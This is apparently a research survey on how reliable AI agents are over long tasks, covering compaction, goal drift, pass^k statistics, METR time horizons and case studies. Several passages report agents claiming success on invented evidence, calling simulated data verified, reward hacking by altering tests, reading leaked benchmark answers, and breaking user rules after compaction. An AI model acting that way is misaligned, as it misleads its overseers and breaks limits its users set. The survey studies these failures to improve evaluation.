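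With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a larger set of runs, which included deliberate attempts to push the rule out, Chen also checked which summaries still contained it. Agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary included it.

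Further tests on GLM-5.1 showed that the missing rule was the cause. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. It had done well after compaction because it wrote better summaries. When it worked from the DeepSeek model's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time.

Rules specific to one organization were the most vulnerable. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many harnesses do not compact, but it raised the rate by 50 points when a user gave the same rule during the conversation.

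Chen's summaries were very short, which may make the problem look worse than it is in practice. The share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23% as the limit dropped from 300 words to 15. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found little harm from compaction on realistic long tasks. Two models with million-token context windows performed about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens.

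Both results can be true. A coding agent can recover many lost facts by rereading its files, and a benchmark mostly measures whether the finished work passes its tests. But a rule about whom to email may not be in the files, and the code can pass every test even if the agent breaks that rule.

According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), a model that receives a mostly correct summary tends to treat it as complete and does not go back to the documentation or code. Small omissions then accumulate over several compactions. In Chen's tests, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

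### Goal drift

An agent can also depart from an instruction that is still in its context. Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent's behaviour moves away from its original objective. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment fund that Arike and colleagues designed in 2025. The agent is instructed to maximize profit, while news and stakeholder messages pressure it to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

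The models did worse when they took over a run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction after 30 steps by GPT-4o-mini. Models that reasoned first were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

In another version, the instructions called for low emissions at first and profit later, and GPT-4o-mini had failed to make the switch. Most of the models that took over from it correctly put new money into profitable companies, but they didn't correct its earlier mistakes. They kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget.

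A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system message partway through a run without announcing it. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Claude usually switched to the new goal. These results come from ten runs per model in one artificial setting, and an inherited history had a different effect in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room.

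### False beliefs carried forward

In one run on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. Its command to enter the repository's folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control software reported that the folder was not a repository.

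Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Failure as a Process* to illustrate a common pattern. They analysed 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people read each failed run in full and decided the final labels. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The *decisive error*, the one that led to the failure, came at a median of step 7. Half of the failed runs were "beyond recovery" by about step 12, meaning that the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible. The first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16.

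In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, or could easily have checked it. Unverified assumptions about the task or the software environment accounted for 31%, and a lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33%.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible. In 24%, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these attempts took 39% of all the steps after that point. In 26%, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, usually starting at or after the same point. A confident final report may therefore result from an error made much earlier.

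Wang and colleagues, who described the renamed account, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Often no agent mentioned the evidence. In other cases an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

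An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state completely. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan based on the same false belief, so the loop returned in a different form.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. An AI, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human checked a sample of it. Existing human labels for 88 of the runs allow a partial comparison, and in 59% of those runs they placed the decisive mistake within one step of Claude's starting point. Many of the runs were also short, and some ended for reasons other than an agent's mistake. In more than half of the 29 runs by the Magentic-One system, the harness itself produced the final answer, typically after a content filter blocked a call to the model.

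The study also includes only failed runs. If an agent had noticed an error and removed it completely, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The finding that no response fully worked is therefore unsurprising, and we can't use it to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes. We also don't know how often agents in successful runs ignore evidence without any harm.

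### When agents recover

Zhao and colleagues' study of coding runs is more useful here because it includes 610 successful runs. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Every failed run also contained an error, so about 27% of all runs with errors succeeded. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may well do better.

Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). Agents in successful runs reacted to at least one signal 92% of the time, while agents in failed runs did so before recovery became impossible only 37% of the time. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Simple errors are easier to react to and repair, which may explain some of these differences.

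An agent can also complete a long chain of steps without any lasting error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The computation has 64 rounds and took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to make the calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one round to the next. A single wrong digit would make the fingerprint wrong.

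At one provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these were exactly right. This 62% success rate corresponds to about one lasting error in 400 steps. Another 71 runs there produced no fingerprint, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted a development run. If all of these count as failures, the success rate is 20%.

The runs collapsed unless the model's earlier reasoning was sent back to it on every turn. Thinking models did well in Sinha and colleagues' experiment even though the set-up deleted their earlier reasoning, but their task was a running sum, which requires only the latest total and the next word. MD5 requires the model to keep its place in a long procedure and rearrange four numbers in every round. Deleting old text helps when it removes mistakes the agent no longer needs to see, but does harm when it removes the agent's working notes.

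The MD5 runs succeeded mainly because the model avoided errors. When it did copy a number wrongly, the error spread through the rest of the computation. Serval's counting task shows that a model can recover from an error when it is given the correct value. Partway through a run, Serval changed the count in the model's own history to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number and never corrected it. When the correct count appeared before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

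Starting over can also help. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round. When they had it solve each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy improved, because errors in one attempt couldn't carry over to another.

In most jobs, an agent has no perfect source for the right value, but it can check many of its assumptions quickly. In the website run, a one-word command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3. The agent had received no error message, so nothing prompted it to check.

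## Testing an agent before a long run

The agent that built a website in the wrong folder gave its user no warning beforehand. To learn how often an agent makes mistakes like that, someone has to run it many times on similar jobs and count the failures. Most published scores show how many tasks an agent completed when it tried each one once. This measures the agent's ability, but not its reliability, which is whether it completes the same task every time.

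### One try, any try, every try

Testers use three different success rates. *Pass@1* is the chance that an agent completes a task on a single try. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

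pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries (pass@8), but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). Pass@k is the useful figure when a verifier, such as a test suite or proof checker, can pick out the good attempt. If the agent does the same kind of job every night and its results go straight into use, the user needs pass^k.

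These formulas apply to a single task, but a benchmark score averages results over many tasks. Agents that behave very differently can have the same average.

| Agent with 90% success on one try | At least one of 8 tries | All 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

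Real agents differ from the first row. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, 61% on one try would have implied only 2% on all eight. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less often. METR later found a similar pattern with GPT-5.

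Estimating pass^k therefore requires running each task at least k times. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives an estimate that is too high on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, that method averages 55% over many ten-run tests, while the true pass^8 is 43%.

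### How many runs are enough

A short trial without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent fails a share f of the time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the 95% upper bound on f at the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than a few runs, that bound is close to 3/n. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a hundred with a rate as high as 3%.

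The number of runs needed grows if some of them fail.

| Failures seen in the trial | Runs needed to show 90% success | 95% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A tester should decide how many runs to do before starting. Someone who keeps adding runs until the record looks good enough will sometimes approve an agent that is too unreliable.

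The table also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the work the agent will do. Six runs on each of 50 tasks give much less information than single runs on 300 different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third never do and the rest succeed half the time, those 300 runs estimate the average success rate about as precisely as single runs on 69 different tasks. A tester with a limited budget who wants to know the average should therefore add tasks before adding repeats. Repeats are useful for identifying the tasks on which the agent succeeds only sometimes.

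The cost of testing depends mostly on how long the runs are. Khanal and colleagues paid less than a cent per run using open models, most of which were allowed no more than a few dozen steps. Three hundred four-hour runs take 1,200 hours of agent time, and a person may have to judge the results if no program can.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons, the best-known attempt to measure agents on longer work, are based on how long tasks take people. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is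 two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while testing the task for faults.

Next, METR picks a harness for the model and fixes spurious failures using a small set of development tasks. It then launches six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. A full evaluation has roughly a thousand runs. In theory they take about a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair.

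A program scores most runs, and agents sometimes get the score without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent told to make code pass its tests might alter the tests. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR also checks whether the agent ran out of tokens.

METR then fits its log-logistic curve and finds the task lengths at which the predicted success rate crosses 50% and 80%. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamplings of its tasks and runs. The interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of similar tasks.

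The choice of tasks greatly affects the measured horizon. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed several dozen others. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also moved to new testing software, which on the old tasks raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. Most of these changes were within the published error bars, but the new GPT-4 figure fell below its old interval of 4 to 16 minutes. A correction to the curve-fitting, described by METR (2026) in March, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to another 20%.

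The human times are uncertain too, although METR's curve treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. This modest increase assumes that the errors are random. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than a typical expert by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of improvement was much more stable, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation.

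### The top of the scale

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. It was about one-fifth as long in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. To show 99% success at a single task length, an agent would need to complete 299 different tasks of about that length without a failure. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to many hours.

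The 50% horizon has a similar problem for long tasks. A test can find the length at which an agent fails half the time only if it includes enough tasks that the agent fails. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When a model completes most of the long tasks too, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, so a few results can change the estimate a lot.

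By early 2026, time-horizon estimates for some models were already very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but writes that she does not take the specific number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

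METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

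If a model has a 50% horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it would fail one in five tasks that take an expert a working day. Rapid improvement also limits how long a test result stays useful. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an agent tested last spring had a horizon about a quarter as long as that of today's agents.

### What repeated runs reveal

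Over 24 months of new models, agents' accuracy climbed steadily while their overall reliability rose only a little, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The tracker follows 15 agents on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions that often require web browsing. It runs each task several times, rewords the instructions, and makes tools fail on purpose. It then combines twelve measures into scores for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

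Part of that gap comes from how the tracker defines reliability. Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. This equals 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, and its score drops to 0 if it improves enough to succeed half the time. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 17%, scores 0.80 on this measure, and the most accurate, at 80%, scores 0.85. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but not accuracy. A buyer who wants an agent that is both capable and dependable would learn more from pass^k.

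An earlier version of the formula overestimated the spread between runs and gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored 0, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36. Four outside readers independently found the mistake.

Some of the tracker's other measures are more informative for long runs. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for coping with tools that visibly broke. The agents were more sensitive to changes in the wording of the task, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. A trial with one carefully written instruction may therefore overstate how well an agent will do when several people write its instructions.

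The agents were also poor at telling which of their own answers were wrong. The tracker measures this as the chance that an agent gave more confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent scored lowest, so its stated confidence would hardly help someone decide which results to check.

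### Making the task longer

The tasks in τ-bench take only minutes, so they can't show what happens as work gets longer. To test that, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks equally into four groups by how long they would take a person, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

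With the simpler harness, average success on one try was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on those of up to two hours, and 52% on the longest. The decline depended on the kind of work. With partial credit for finished subtasks, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

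Results on short tasks were a poor guide to results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each completed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Llama completed 55% and Qwen 34%. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on short tasks and fourth on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their data do not support this well. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short ones. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33% success, and the model achieved 22%. Across all ten models, however, it predicts an average of 46%, which is below the 51% they achieved. The factor of four is also a guess, since the long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones.

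The paper's test for "meltdown", meaning a collapse into incoherent behaviour, has a more basic problem. It raises an alarm when an agent's recent tool calls become too varied. At the chosen threshold, that means four or more different tools in five calls, which can be sensible behaviour. An agent stuck repeating one call would not trigger it. The two models with the most alarms on the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, were also among the three most successful, so the alarm may be detecting thorough work as well as confusion.

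The second of the two harnesses let the agent save notes, which then appeared in its instructions on every turn. This lowered partial-credit scores for six of the ten models and made little difference to the other four, even though notes seem like an obvious help on long tasks. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. A user who changes the harness after a trial should run the trial again.

### When the test itself is faulty

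A benchmark can overstate an agent's reliability if the agent finds the answers. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answer to its task. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The researchers closed all three routes. They also found errors that made agents look worse than they were, including a missing software component that caused every task with an Excel file to fail.

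Runs that never finish can also distort a result. In a pilot for their study, Khanal and colleagues used three models through free accounts with a daily limit. The models reached the limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which made their success rates look up to 15% better. A tester should decide the number of runs in advance, account for every one, and look into any that are missing. The final study stopped each run once the model had read 120,000 tokens in total, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

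### What clean tasks leave out

Most test tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have a result that a program can check. Ordinary work often has none of these features. Like the agent, the people METR times don't know the background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project might do a "two-hour" task in much less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

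Automatic scoring misses some faults that an employer would notice. Code can pass its tests and still be badly documented or hard to maintain. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and the original time-horizon paper found much lower performance on "messier" tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six leading models on its own work (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

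An agent's average success rate can mislead a team about how well the agent will do that team's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform inside the company's research teams. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

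Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. He puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with nearly 27 hours for the best models on METR's scale. The 27-hour figure is extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Naam also addresses the objection that real requests can be vague or impossible. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But a user's own requests will include some vague or impossible ones too, and an unsupervised agent has to do something with them.

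Test runs also tend to start from a clean set of files. Khanal and colleagues gave the agent a fresh copy of the files for every run, which is good experimental practice because it keeps one run from affecting the next. In a real office, the agent may find files that another agent left half-finished, and colleagues may edit a document while the agent is working. Tests with a clean start also miss that some models continue in the wrong direction when they take over a run that has already drifted.

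An organization can cover part of this gap by testing the agent on jobs its staff have already completed. It can give the agent the original files and request, including whatever was unclear in the request, and have the person who did the job judge the result. Twenty-nine such jobs without a failure would be enough to show 90% success on that kind of work. The organization has to keep the finished versions where the agent can't reach them, or the agent may submit one as its own work.

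## Choosing the work: what long runs have produced

Published accounts of long runs can help an organization decide which jobs to try when it tests an agent on work its staff have already done. In August 2026, agents wrote a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But leading models tested earlier in the year damaged about a quarter of the content of ordinary work documents over 20 edits. In general, agents have done better on work that a program can check than on work that only a person can judge.

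### Mathematics with a proof checker

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if the exponent n is 3 or more. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. A computer can check such a proof only after someone *formalizes* it, which means rewriting it in a language that makes every step explicit. The usual choice is Lean, which is both a programming language and the program that checks the proofs. Mathematicians expected the formalization to take years.

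Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished the formalization in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, containing 29,511 theorems that build up to the final one. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, occasionally told the agents which parts to finish first.

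Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, so a mistake in an agent's proof can't pass unnoticed into later work. In a project of this size, even rare undetected mistakes would add up. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 5%.

Lean does not check whether a statement is worth proving. The agents sometimes wrote intermediate statements that were false. These could not corrupt the final theorem, because no agent could have proved them, but they could waste a lot of time, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. The reviewers also made mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent approved a false lemma on the last morning because it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and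 found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof.

The agents' platform checked each piece of the proof separately before marking the theorem as proved. The team then recompiled everything from source as a single project. Two outside programs also checked the released files. One confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and the other, a separately written version of Lean's core, accepted every part of the proof. A second checker is useful because checkers have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 accept a very short, bogus proof.

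A checker alone was not enough to complete the project. In several earlier attempts, the agents made some progress and then lost track of the state of the work. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they forgot which results depended on which and duplicated work. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems it needs, so agents can look up which pieces are ready to work on. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse results. This kept the plan outside any agent's context window, where compaction could not damage it.

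In November, a larger team of agents proved the theorem again, without Prove2Me or direction from a researcher (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
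| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About one-seventh as many |

The second team started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. One agent acted as lead and assigned work to the other 999. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left.

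The two times are therefore not directly comparable. A team formalizing a theorem for the first time has no tested definitions or proved lemmas to start from. The second run was also short in clock time, but a thousand agents working for 28.7 hours could have used up to 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years for a single agent. The success rate of such runs cannot be estimated from two published successes, because Anthropic does not say how many attempts failed.

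The first proof is correct but hard to maintain. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with human-written Lean, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. After an upgrade to a newer version of Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the proof holds can ignore these problems, but they would be serious in most software.

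### Software that passes its tests

Software is partly checkable. A test can show whether a program gives the right output, but not whether an engineer will be able to change the program next year.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured both as agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Its benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent whose first version assumed that every file would be in Python has to rewrite much of its code. The agent starts each stage with a fresh context and sees only the new specification and the files it left behind, and no person intervenes. Hidden tests then check the new features and all the old ones.

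None of the 15 models completed any of the problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages and took about six minutes per stage. This measure is harsh because one bug from the second stage can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages without the tests carried over from earlier stages, and 66.8% when only the core features counted. So it usually delivered the main feature but often missed an error case or a less obvious requirement.

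To measure maintainability, Orlanski and colleagues calculated how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They gave each function a weight,

weight = C × √L

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. *Erosion* is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

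Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in those projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the projects. Erosion also rose over time in the human projects, but in only 53% of them.

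The comparison with people is limited because many of the human projects are mature and their maintainers have had years to clean them up, while the agents were told only to solve the problem. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it then passed every test at only 18 stages, down from 29. Some of that drop may be chance, since the average drop across the three models tested this way was 2.4 percentage points. On average, code written with these instructions started out tidier but got worse from stage to stage about as fast as code written without them.

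Newer models appear to have the same problem. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (2026) reports that Dex Horthy, the founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, reran six of the problems, with 30 stages in total. Fable and Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30 stages. That 33% looks better than 14.8%, but the sample is small and the six problems may be easier than the rest. Every model still accumulated defects as the problems went on.

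HumanLayer had also tried this on its own product, letting agents build software under light supervision for three or four months. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The code grew to 30,000 to 40,000 lines and included what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine" spread over four processes. The company eventually archived all of it. This is one team's experience, told in an interview, and Horthy's company sells tools that keep engineers involved in agents' work.

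Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the existing code they read, so one poor decision becomes a precedent for the next. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier mistakes are in the files instead of the context window, so clearing the context would not remove them. In SlopCodeBench, the code decayed even though every stage began with a fresh context.

### Documents edited again and again

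Few documents come with tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well models preserve documents by giving the models pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original document, so a program can measure the damage without a human grader.

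The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of documents, from recipes and subtitles to music notation and Python code. The originals are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and come with related material that the model doesn't need. Each run has 20 edits in ten pairs. Each edit is a separate session, and nobody checks the document between edits. The scoring program compares content and ignores formatting, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does.

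The table shows how much of the original content survived for five of the 19 models.

| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. A short trial would have missed important differences between models. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits, but Kimi had preserved much more of the content by the end.

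Individual documents usually went through several edits almost unharmed and then lost a lot at once, rather than decaying slowly and steadily as these averages suggest. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total damage. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. A reviewer who finds the first few edits perfect has therefore learned little about the next ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice from the document's length, while the leading models mostly left the content in place but made it wrong.

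The damage kept growing, but more slowly than it would have at a constant rate of loss. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same proportion each time, 56% would have remained after ten pairs, not 71.5%. One likely reason is that some documents and edits are much harder than others, so the same documents keep losing content. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the losses showed no sign of stopping, and GPT-5.4 had preserved 58.7% of the content by the end.

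Longer documents suffered more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of documents with 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those with 10,000.

Most of these results come from models that returned the whole edited document in a single response, without tools. Laban and colleagues also gave four models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run code. All four did worse with it, by an average of 6 percentage points. A better harness might help. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems add checks that the basic harness lacked. Newer models should also do better, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved only 14.7%, compared with 71.5% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

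Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of the Python files. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains.

### Running a business

Early agents that ran small businesses failed in strange ways. In Vending-Bench, a simulation introduced by the testing company Andon Labs in early 2025, an agent manages a vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its business had failed, tried to close it, and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. That spring, in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and at one point claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

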